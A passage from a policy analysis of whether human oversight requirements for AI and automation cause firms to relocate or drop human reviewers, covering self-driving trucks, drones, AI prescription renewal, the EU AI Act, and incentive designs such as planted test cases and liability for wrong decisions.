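The mining company Rio Tinto has run iron ore trains with nobody on board in Western Australia since 2018, which shows that heavy freight trains can run without crews where the regulator allows it. But Rio Tinto owns its railway, which crosses remote country where it is expensive to take drivers to and from the trains. US railroads have busier lines and many more road crossings. These differences could explain much of the gap in automation even if the United States had no staffing requirements.

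US airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, but manufacturers have still worked on automation. Airbus demonstrated automatic taxiing, take-off and landing with an A350 in 2020, and it has worked on letting one pilot fly the cruise phase of long flights while the other rests. The EU's aviation safety agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show that such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots in the cockpit.

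Airbus presumably invested in this because it thought the rules might change, which would let airlines use two pilots on long flights that now carry three or four.

The earlier removal of flight engineers from cockpits shows how quickly firms can drop a human role once the authorities allow it. Many large airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets. Boeing then converted 767s that it was already building from three-person to two-person cockpits. The technology already allowed two-person crews, but the expectation of a third crew member had delayed the change.

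US rules let some small cargo planes fly with one pilot. In 2023, Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, flew a Cessna Caravan with nobody on board. No airliner manufacturer has done this with a passenger jet. This fits the claim that staffing rules discourage autonomy, but small cargo planes are also much easier to automate and put fewer lives at risk.

The claim is therefore fairly well supported for cockpits and less so for trains, where union agreements and the nature of the railway matter at least as much as the law.

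### Grading the cases

An oversight rule caused a firm to remove the human if the firm would have kept the human without the rule. If the firm would have removed the human later anyway, the rule hastened the removal. Otherwise, the removal was independent of the rule.

| Case | Grade | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's driverless design | Independent | Google decided in 2013 because test users stopped paying attention |
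| Driverless taxis in the United States | Independent | Companies also removed drivers in states that did not require one |
| Driverless taxis in China | Possibly hastened | The guidelines require three times as many people for taxis that are not fully autonomous |
| IDx-DR | Independent | Patients lacked access to specialists |
| ChestLink | Independent | Hospitals want to save radiologists' time |
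| Claude Code | Independent | No law required approval |
| US freight trains | No removal | Union agreements kept crews before the federal rule existed |
| Airliner cockpits | No removal | The two-pilot rule still binds, and the flight engineer went once the authorities accepted smaller crews |

These well-known cases may not be typical. Google had good reason to publicise its account of sleepy drivers, but a lender that dismissed its loan officers to avoid an oversight duty would probably keep quiet about it.

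The grade for China is the least certain. Local authorities may set stricter requirements than the national guidelines, so researchers could compare cities that allow one supervisor for three taxis with cities that still require a person in every vehicle. If the guidelines sped up autonomy, companies that operate mainly in the stricter cities should have spent more on qualifying for remote supervision, as long as they expected those cities to allow it eventually.

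## Do firms move to places with weaker oversight rules?

Some firms do, but often to avoid rules that aren't about human oversight. Uber left California to avoid a testing permit, and truck developers went to Texas partly because California banned their vehicles altogether. Both kept people on board after they moved. Rules requiring a human had more influence on where companies started delivering blood by drone and renewing prescriptions with AI.

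People use "relocation" for four different things:

- *Moving operations.* A firm stops an activity in one place and continues it in another, as Uber did with its test cars.
- *Launching first elsewhere.* A firm starts where the rules allow its product, and may enter the stricter place later.
- *Withholding a product.* A firm stays where it is but does not offer the product to customers in the stricter place.
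- *Sending review abroad.* The AI and its customers stay where they are, but the people who check the AI work in another country.

Moving to a place with weaker oversight rules adds to full automation only if the firm then does without people it would have kept at the old site.

### Uber takes its test cars to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began a self-driving pilot in San Francisco without the permit California required. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week later, according to Fortune (2017), and Uber immediately trucked its fleet to Arizona, which required no special permit.

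Uber argued that it didn't need California's permit for testing autonomous cars because people monitored its cars. The state's rules defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving programme, said in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the company's cars needed monitoring at all times and worked like a Tesla on Autopilot. He treated the permit as an automation-triggered rule, which a firm can avoid by keeping a human operator. But California required a driver ready to take over in every autonomous test car, so on his reading hardly any test car would have needed the permit. Twenty other companies were testing under it, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Fleet to Arizona* (2016).

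Uber moved its self-driving tests from San Francisco to Arizona to avoid California's permit, which required companies to report crashes and how often drivers took over. The duty to have a human in the car doesn't explain the move, because Uber already had a person in the driver's seat and an engineer in the passenger seat. Uber could have met the permit's conditions, and it got the permit in March 2017. Arizona's governor had also invited Uber, which said it was "excited" to have his support, according to SiliconANGLE's *Losing battle over self-driving cars in SF, Uber moves tests to Arizona* (2016).

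On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes, according to the official accident report, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board found that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

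Uber had made her the main safeguard. It had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, which avoided the crash in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, so she had no colleague beside her who might have noticed the phone.

The investigators also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. A stricter state might have asked Uber how it kept its operators attentive. But California's permit did not require a second person either, so the crash might still have happened if Uber had stayed there.

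### Why truck developers chose Texas

Kodiak, Aurora and Gatik, three self-driving truck developers with roots in California, went to Texas to test their vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Companies Are Leaving California For Texas*. Texas had passed a law in 2017 that gave autonomous trucks a legal way to operate on its roads. California barred autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds until April 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly attributes the limit to the greater damage that heavy vehicles cause in a collision.

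The ban applied even with a driver at the wheel, so it was not a human oversight requirement. California's legislature did pass bills that would have required a human in the truck. A 2023 bill would have kept safety drivers in heavy trucks for at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The Teamsters union sponsored it, and technology companies and business groups opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed a nearly identical bill a year later. A narrower bill on delivery vehicles stalled in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025).

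None of these bills became law, so they could have affected companies only through the threat that they might pass. FleetOwner's *Newsom vetoes California's anti-autonomous truck bill* blames the state's "political atmosphere" for pushing Kodiak and Waymo to do most of their testing in Texas. But the effect of the threat is hard to separate from the effect of the ban, because a company that could not test in California had little reason to wait for the outcome of a bill.

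California's ban also does not explain why the companies chose Texas in particular. Newsom (2024), in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, counted 35 jurisdictions that allowed testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and described California as the only state actively prohibiting them. Developers could have avoided the ban by spreading across those 35, but all of the companies developing driverless trucks, at least ten, planned to begin in Texas, according to Axios' *Driverless trucks are rolling in Texas, ushering in new era* (2025).

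Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023) reports that Texas had busy freight routes and good weather as well as business-friendly policies. An executive quoted by Trucking Dive adds that Houston lies on freight routes of more than 600 miles and that Texas has workers experienced with autonomous vehicles. So California's ban explains why the trucks were absent there, but customers and climate probably explain much of how firms chose among the states that allowed them.

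### Texas trucks that still carried people

Companies in Texas did not remove the human from their vehicles as soon as they were allowed to. Aurora launched a driverless service between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, with an observer in the back seat on some trips. In May it moved the observer to the driver's seat. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's head, Urmson (2025), explains that the truck maker PACCAR asked for the change because its vehicle contained prototype parts, but insists that the truck could operate safely without the observer.

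So a supplier put a person back where the law did not require one. Aurora got around PACCAR's objection by switching to another manufacturer's trucks for its new generation, which it introduced in July 2026 and which needs no human in the cab (Transport Topics, *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026). PACCAR still had no plans to remove drivers from its own autonomous trucks (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026). Kodiak also still had observers on its Dallas–Houston trucks in September 2026, but planned to remove them by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026).

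Federal limits on driving hours, meant to keep truck drivers from driving while tired, give companies another reason to remove the driver. A single driver may drive for at most 11 hours before taking ten hours off. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, which takes nearly 17 hours at 60 miles an hour. The required break extends the trip to about 27 hours for a single human driver.

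This is close to the unequal burden that the backfire argument depends on, because the limit applies to a truck with a human driver but not to one without. Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) quotes an inspection specialist who explains that the driving limits apply to a safety driver who may have to take over, but not to an observer who has no interaction with the vehicle. The limits therefore make it more expensive to use a safety driver, who could prevent a crash, than an observer.

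The driving limits apply in every state and are not an oversight requirement, but they would have made California's vetoed bills more costly to comply with. The safety operator those bills required would probably have had to rest like any other driver, so the truck would have had to wait or carry a second operator.

### The trucks return to California

In April 2026 California replaced its ban with a staged permit that requires a safety driver at first. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August, and Kodiak was already running a handful of trucks around its Mountain View office (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Kodiak's chief executive called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

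The two companies entered the state as soon as it let them test, even though it required a safety driver. This suggests that the requirement had not kept them away. But they still run their commercial services elsewhere, and a few test trucks near an office are a small commitment. The rules may not last, because the Teamsters have asked a court to repeal them, arguing that the state failed to study the rules' economic impact properly.

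Texas has become stricter. Since 28 May 2026 companies have needed a state authorisation to operate automated vehicles commercially, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The vehicles must, among other things, have a recording device and be able to reach a safe state after a failure (Fox 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026)), but they do not need a human operator. The requirement does not seem to have deterred Aurora, which launched its trucks without observers two months later.

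### Did American rules send Zipline to Rwanda?

Zipline, a Californian company, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone in 2016. In the United States, a drone pilot must normally be able to see the aircraft at all times (AASHTO Journal, *FAA Authorizes Drone Package Flights in Dallas*). Companies that wanted to fly further often had to post visual observers along the route. McNabb (2016) wrote that the line-of-sight rule prevented a similar programme in the United States.

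The rule would have made Zipline's deliveries uneconomical. Its drones could fly 75 miles on a round trip, at about the cost of a motorcycle delivery. If each observer could watch two miles of the route, each flight to a hospital at the edge of that range would have needed about 19 observers. In Rwanda, people supervised the flights without seeing the aircraft, using information the drones sent to their base and to air traffic control.

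Zipline's chief executive, Keller Rinaudo, gave some support in 2016 to the claim that firms move to places with weaker oversight rules. He told KQED that US airspace was among the world's most complicated, which made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "even more risk-averse than most regulators". He expected drone delivery to start where the need was great and the airspace relatively empty.

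But he also had reasons to choose Rwanda that were unrelated to American rules. According to MIT Technology Review, the founders had searched the developing world for ways to save lives with drones. When an interviewer later asked him why Zipline had started in Rwanda, he said it wanted to launch with a national healthcare system, and that the health minister had understood the idea (Drone News Africa's *Zipline founder on company's journey so far* (2024)). He did not mention the FAA, but this is only weak evidence that its rules didn't influence the choice, because by then Zipline needed the agency's goodwill.

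The line-of-sight rule explains well why Zipline did not start in the United States, but it only partly explains why the company chose Rwanda. Rwanda also offered a single national customer and hospitals that urgently needed blood. An American hospital with good roads and working refrigerators would have gained less from the service, even if the FAA had allowed it.

Zipline operated only in Africa for its first six years. In September 2023 the FAA (2023) let it deliver packages around Salt Lake City without visual observers, and later gave Zipline and its competitor Wing similar permission around Dallas. These are individual authorisations, so the normal line-of-sight rule still applies to everyone else. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for longer flights, under which people would supervise the operation as a whole and would not have to keep each drone in sight. The FAA had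 until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which was still under government review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

US states generally allow only licensed clinicians to prescribe drugs. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the New York company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. A 2024 state law allows Utah's AI office to relax rules temporarily for companies testing new uses of AI.

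The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes drugs for attention disorders and painkillers with a risk of abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handles that class alone. This resembles a staged permit, although 250 cases are too few to reliably reveal rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, the doctors would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 250.

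The reserved-decision rule explains Doctronic's choice of location better than it explains the choice in any of the vehicle cases. Doctronic could launch in Utah because the state was willing to suspend the rule. Utah has only about 1 per cent of the US population, so a company looking for customers would have started in a larger state.

Doctronic did not have to move its office, but patients must be in Utah to use the service. Patients elsewhere still need a clinician for the same renewal. The case also does not show that the prescribing rule made Doctronic want to automate. A renewal costs the patient $4, and a company could hardly offer that price if a doctor had to read every request, so Doctronic would have had the same reason to remove the doctor in a country with no such rule.

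### Why moving abroad does not end the EU's duties

A firm that serves European customers gains little under the AI Act by leaving the EU. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Suppose a German lender sends its loan applications to a company in Singapore, which runs them through an AI system and returns a recommendation for each. Under Article 2(1)(c), the Singapore company is a deployer covered by the Act. Once the high-risk duties apply, it will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, just as a company in Frankfurt would. Without Article 2(1)(c), the lender could say it uses no AI system, and the Singapore company could say it has no business in the EU. The Act's preamble explains the provision with a similar example, in which an EU firm contracts out high-risk work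 to a firm abroad.

The preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, which suggests a limit. If a Canadian employer ranks applicants for a job in Toronto and someone forwards the list to a colleague in Paris, the Act probably does not apply. But the article itself contains no such limit, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give the preamble.

Enforcement is also harder abroad, because European authorities cannot easily inspect or fine a company in Singapore that has no staff or assets in the EU. But if the company has a German client, they can easily reach that client, which has reason to prefer a supplier that can prove it complies. Moving does not reliably end a firm's duties unless the firm also gives up European use of its system.

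### Threats to leave and actual departures

In a 2022 survey by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, 16 per cent of 113 European AI start-ups (about 18 firms) said they were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development because of the planned AI Act. The survey counted these two responses together, although only the first involves moving elsewhere. It also asked about the Act as a whole, so the results do not show how many firms objected to human oversight.

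A firm loses nothing by saying it might leave, and doing so may persuade legislators to weaken a law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since opened offices in several EU cities.

Companies have actually delayed products, though usually because of other laws:

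| Product | First launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR, over the use of people's posts for training |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, on competition |

None of these disputes was about human review of decisions. The products also reached Europe eventually, after delays of four to eighteen months.

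Small firms may behave differently because they cannot spread the cost of compliance over hundreds of millions of users. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's app store to exit. This is much stronger evidence than a survey because it measures what developers did. But the estimate covers the effect of an entire privacy law, and most of those apps made no important decisions that a human could have reviewed.

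If the AI Act's oversight duty were driving firms out of Europe, it would be hard to tell. A start-up that chooses Boston over Berlin does not have to record its reasons, and investors, customers and salaries also draw founders to the United States. Any firm that has already left because of the duty did so before it applied. So far, the evidence supports the claim that European law delays some AI products, but there is little evidence that human oversight requirements drive firms away.

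### Reviewers in another country

A firm can also keep its product where it is and hire cheaper reviewers elsewhere. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, and that about half of the assistants were in the Philippines. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, far below the Chinese minimum of one for every three taxis. The assistants respond when a car's software requests guidance on what to do, but they do not steer the car.

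Waymo would need remote assistants even without an oversight rule, because its cars sometimes get stuck. It most likely hires them in the Philippines because wages are lower there. California's new rules do affect who can do this work. The state first proposed requiring a special permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The final version dropped the permit requirement for assistants, who instead need a valid driver's licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

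The AI Act does not require overseers to work in the EU, so a reviewer in Manila could meet its conditions. The GDPR restricts sending personal data to many countries, which adds legal work but does not usually rule out using reviewers abroad.

Cheaper review gives the lender in the break-even model a reason to keep human reviewers. Its officer costs EUR 32 an hour, or EUR 3 per application, and at an error rate of 2 per cent the lender prefers no reviewer. If someone abroad could do equally good work for EUR 8 an hour, the review would cost EUR 0.75. The average cost per application would then be EUR 2.35, compared with EUR 4.00 with no reviewer. The reviewer abroad would be worth employing even if they caught only 20 per cent of the errors instead of 60.

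She might catch even fewer if she did not know German payslips well, or if a contractor paid her by the file. A contractor's employee may also find it harder than the client's own officer to overrule the client's system. Legislators could respond by requiring reviewers to work in the same country as the applicants, but that would protect local jobs only if the lender kept its reviewers. If the law still allowed full automation, having no reviewer would again be cheaper for this lender than having a local one, so it would remove the reviewer.

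## Can oversight rules be written so that real review pays?

Oversight rules can make real review pay if they let firms review only the doubtful cases, or if they make firms bear the cost of wrong decisions. Requiring a reviewer does neither on its own. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the lender in the break-even model pays EUR 4.00 per application with no human, EUR 4.10 with a token reviewer and EUR 4.60 with a real one. Real review pays only if a rule makes it the cheapest of the three.

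### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

Paying reviewers for accurate results gets more expensive as AI improves, so Yin and colleagues propose paying them for correcting sentinel cases instead. The employer plants a known error in a small share ρ of cases without telling the reviewer which ones, and pays her a bonus *b* for each planted error she corrects.

In their simplest model, a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches a share *e* of the errors. Extra effort now raises her expected bonus at the rate ρ*b* and, as before, her cost at the rate *e*, so she works until *e* = ρ*b*. If the employer seeds 5 per cent of cases (ρ = 0.05) and pays a bonus of 10 (*b* = 10) for each one she corrects, her effort is 0.5. She corrects half the seeded cases, so her expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 per case. This amount doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. If the AI erred 1 per cent of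 the time, an employer that rewarded correct decisions instead would have to pay 49.75 per case for the same effort.

When the decision is a yes or no, a loan officer could collect the bonus on every sentinel case by reversing every decision without opening a file. She would earn 0.50 per case, twice as much as the diligent officer. The lender therefore also has to include cases the AI certainly got right, and deduct money when she reverses them.

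Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of sentinel cases. The employer can reuse old cases in which someone corrected the AI's mistake. These look realistic because the mistakes are real, but there are few of them if the AI is accurate. The employer can also create as many cases as it needs by altering the AI's answers, but the alterations may look odd. If a lender changes the income on a payslip by EUR 5, a careful officer may reasonably ignore it, but even a careless one may notice a change of EUR 5,000.

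If reviewers learn to recognise some planted errors, their effort on an ordinary case depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel case. If that probability falls from 5 to 4 per cent, effort in the simple model falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Effort reaches zero only if reviewers can identify every sentinel case before doing any work. These results come from a model, and Yin and colleagues did not test the bonus on real people.

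### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long used planted errors to test screeners. Screening software occasionally inserts a picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught it. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of the planted threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

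The planted threats are often imperfect. In the same study, 51 screeners rated 600 images containing planted threats from a European airport, and judged that about a third had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then had 83 other screeners search the images to measure whether the flaws gave the threats away. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the luggage were easier to find, but only about a sixth of the images had this flaw. Without it, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 per cent of planted threats instead of 11.7 per cent. So the test can still be useful when reviewers spot some planted cases, at least in baggage screening.

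Planting errors in live loan decisions is riskier than projecting a fake bomb onto a screen, because a real applicant is waiting for the decision. If the lender altered 5,000 of its 100,000 live decisions and failed to undo one in every thousand of those changes, five applicants would get the wrong answer because of the test. Using copies of old files avoids this risk, but officers have to review them on top of their normal work. At EUR 3 per review, 5,000 copies would cost EUR 15,000, or 15 cents for each of the 100,000 applications.

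Sentinel cases stop careful review from getting more expensive as the AI improves. They do not make it cheaper than having no reviewer, so this lender would not adopt them voluntarily, but they are more useful to a regulator. When the lender had a one in twenty chance of getting caught, it preferred real review to token review only if the fine exceeded EUR 1 million. If compulsory sentinel tests raised that chance to one in two, a fine of just over EUR 100,000 would be enough. The regulator would still need a penalty for having no human at all. It should also supply the test cases itself, since a lender that ran its own tests could plant easy errors or warn its staff.

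### Bonuses for independent judgement

An employer could also pay people for working out the answer themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a worker who gains γ if the final answer is right, loses β if it is wrong, and bears a cost λ if she works it out herself. She accepts the AI's answer whenever

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − λ/(γ + β),

where the two probabilities are the AI's and her own chances of being right. If γ is 3, β is 2 and λ is 1, the last term is 0.2. A worker who is right 80 per cent of the time will then accept the answer of an AI that is right only 65 per cent of the time. She is behaving rationally, because the better answer is not worth the effort to her. A bonus of λ/*P*(human), here 1.25, for each correct answer she works out herself removes the distortion.

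They tested such bonuses on 180 people recruited online, split into three groups of 60 with the same maximum pay. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose their own.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
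| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for a correct answer of one's own | None | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose their own answer but gave the AI's | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed people's behaviour far more than their accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant differences in accuracy, but these are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is well within what chance would ordinarily produce in groups of 60. The targeted bonus seemed to help most on images that people judge better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent. It also made the work more mentally demanding.

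Some participants admitted they chose to "solve" images on which they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. If a lender paid its officers to write their own assessments, the officers might likewise reword the AI's. Sentinel cases are harder to exploit this way, because an officer earns nothing for copying the AI's answer to one.

### Checklists or tests

A legislator who wants real review has to define it in a way that someone can check. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe options ranging from checklists to empirical tests.

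An auditor using a checklist confirms that the reviewer has had training, that someone has warned her about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This is quick and works much the same at every firm, but a firm can tick every box while its reviewers miss most errors. In an empirical test, reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice its errors and override them correctly. This gives much better evidence, but it requires people who know how to run experiments. The results may not carry over from hiring to lending, and it is unclear how often a firm should repeat the test as its software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt.

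The cost per application depends heavily on the size of the firm. Our lender needs about five full-time officers to review 100,000 applications. If each of them reviews the same 100 sentinel cases, their time costs EUR 1,500. If specialists charge EUR 50 to prepare each case, the whole test costs EUR 6,500, or 6.5 cents per application. A lender with 2,000 applications and one part-time officer would pay EUR 5,300, or EUR 2.65 per application. That is nearly as much as the review itself, so small lenders would have to share a set of cases.

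Someone also has to set the pass mark. Baum and Laux point out that there is no "ground truth" for how safe is safe enough. Accuracy, at least, has a minimum that can be calculated. If the AI errs in 2 per cent of cases and the officer wrongly changes 1 per cent of its correct decisions, she must catch 49 per cent of the errors to avoid making the results worse. There is no similar minimum for fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once.

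A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. An officer who knows she is being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, which is a good reason to hide the test cases in her normal work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that oversight depends on whether the overseer can detect the error and whether the available interventions work. A test of an insurance coordinator should therefore check both whether she notices the mistake and whether her correction changes the patient's care.

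Some proposals would make testing human oversight a condition of using AI. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) called for the AI Act to require an empirical test of human oversight for every high-risk use, and for reviewers to get feedback on their past decisions. An article in The Parliament Magazine from the same period proposes randomised trials, and says a system should not be used in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad algorithmic advice over several rounds, even when they were told how the algorithm worked. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, and that staff should regularly work without the AI, as pilots fly without autopilot.

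Such a rule has to state what happens when reviewers fail the test. If the firm must improve the oversight or stop using the system, it has a strong reason to invest in its reviewers. But if it may dismiss them and let the system decide, a firm that wants full automation has a reason to fail the test.

### Alternatives to reviewing every case

A legislator can also give up on having a person review each decision. The main alternatives differ in how much automation they allow and in how firms could abuse them.

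| Alternative | Is full automation allowed? | Main cost | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by risk | Yes, for cases nobody selects | Officers for the doubtful cases | Set the AI to report high confidence |
| Review on appeal | Yes, for first decisions | Officers for people who object | Make appeals slow or hard to find |
| Performance permit | Yes, if the system passes alone | Large tests, repeated after updates | Test on easy cases |
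| Liability for outcomes | Yes | Compensation and insurance | Operate through a company with few assets |
| Institutional oversight | Only for some decisions | Studies and public review | Commission a flattering study |

**Sampling by risk** has the best economic case. The experiments by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky support it, and our lender would choose it even without the threat of a fine, because reviewing only the uncertain fifth of applications costs it less than reviewing none.

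A regulator can guard against an overconfident AI by requiring officers to review a small random sample of the applications it marks as certain. Reviewing 1 per cent of these 80,000 applications costs EUR 2,400. At the claimed error rate of 0.5 per cent, officers would find two or three of the roughly four errors in the sample. If the true rate were 5 per cent, they would find about 24. To estimate the overall error rate cheaply, Yin and colleagues would sample each kind of case in proportion to the square root of its expected error rate. That rate is 16 times as high for uncertain applications as for the others, so officers would sample them at four times the rate.

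Somebody has to act on these results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person "over the loop", who sets the system's objectives and reviews its aggregate performance. That person can notice that the AI has got worse at reading payslips, but doesn't help individual applicants it has refused.

Legislators in the UK and Colorado have chosen **review on appeal** for many decisions. It is cheap because few people appeal. Suppose the lender refuses 20,000 applicants, 1,000 of them wrongly, and that 15 per cent of the wrongly refused and 5 per cent of the rest appeal. At EUR 30 for a thorough review, the 1,100 appeals cost EUR 33,000, or 33 cents per application. If the officers recognise 80 per cent of the valid complaints, they correct 120 of the 1,000 wrong refusals. They don't correct any bad loans, because applicants who are approved don't appeal.

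Those 120 corrections save the lender only EUR 24,000, so it would not offer thorough appeals unless the law required it. An authority could discourage firms from obstructing appeals by making them publish how many people appeal and how many succeed.

**A performance permit** allows a firm to operate if its decisions are accurate enough. The staged permits described earlier require a human in the first stage. A performance permit could instead set a maximum error rate for the final decisions and leave the method to the firm, which would favour neither people nor machines. If the limit were 2 per cent, the lender could meet it with an AI that errs in 5 per cent of cases and officers who catch 60 per cent of those errors, or with no officers and an AI that errs in 2 per cent of cases.

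Testing for rare errors is expensive. A firm needs about 3,000 test cases with no serious errors to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000. It may have to repeat the tests after a significant update.

### Making firms pay for wrong decisions

A firm that has to compensate the people it harms has a reason to prevent errors by whatever method works best. The next table shows the lender's cost per application in euros, assuming an error rate of 2 per cent and a loss to the applicant of EUR 300 per error.

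| Compensation | No human | Token review | Real review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **4.00** | 4.10 | 4.60 |
| EUR 300 for every error | 10.00 | 9.80 | **7.00** |
| EUR 300, but applicants can prove only one error in ten | **4.60** | 4.67 | 4.84 |

If the lender must fully compensate applicants for its mistakes, real review is by far its cheapest option, and no authority has to inspect what the reviewers do. The lender would drop the reviewers only once the AI erred in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Below that rate, review also costs the lender and applicants together more than it saves them. But compensation has almost no effect if most applicants cannot prove that the lender made a mistake. The lender would then have to pay EUR 3,000 for each proven error to restore the effect.

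Bauer reaches the same conclusion about contracts between firms. He argues that a provider can credibly show that it keeps capable people behind its AI only by promising to pay if the work fails. The payment must be at least the client's loss divided by the probability that the failure can be established. If the AI and the software that checks it rely on the same model, they tend to miss the same errors, which lowers that probability and raises the required payment.

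Such promises work only if the provider has the money to pay, and insurers began to exclude generative AI from some cover in January 2026. Courts must also be willing to enforce a payment larger than the loss. In Bauer's analysis, American and Austrian law keep the payment close to the loss, while English law may allow several times as much if the client has a legitimate interest to protect. He knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human skill as such an interest.

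The EU withdrew the directive that would have made it easier to sue over AI. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone refused a loan probably could not use it.

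### Justifying the system first

Green's proposal, institutional oversight, would intervene earlier. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm for important decisions before adopting it, instead of appointing someone to watch it afterward.

The agency must first write a report showing that the use does not cross a "red line", meaning that it is not a type of use so harmful that better accuracy or supervision would not make it acceptable. Green puts police facial recognition in this category. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and transparent tests, Green accepts decisions made mainly or entirely by the algorithm, and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm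 is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm may assist only if research shows that it helps.

An agency that wants to combine the two must test the combination before adopting it, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. Green would assume that oversight does not work until the agency has shown that it does. The agency must also keep monitoring after adoption, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

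In the second stage, the public or an elected body has to approve the report. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Because this takes time and money, he would apply it only above a certain level of risk.

The main benefit of institutional oversight is that leaders must answer for choosing the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the technology companies also blamed the people who used their product. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Under institutional oversight, he would have had to defend that figure before anyone used the system.

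The proposal would be harder to apply to a private lender, which has no city council to approve its plans. A financial regulator could approve them instead, but it would hear less from the public. It would also have to resist the lender's argument that foreign competitors face no such delay.

### Being heard, and having someone answerable

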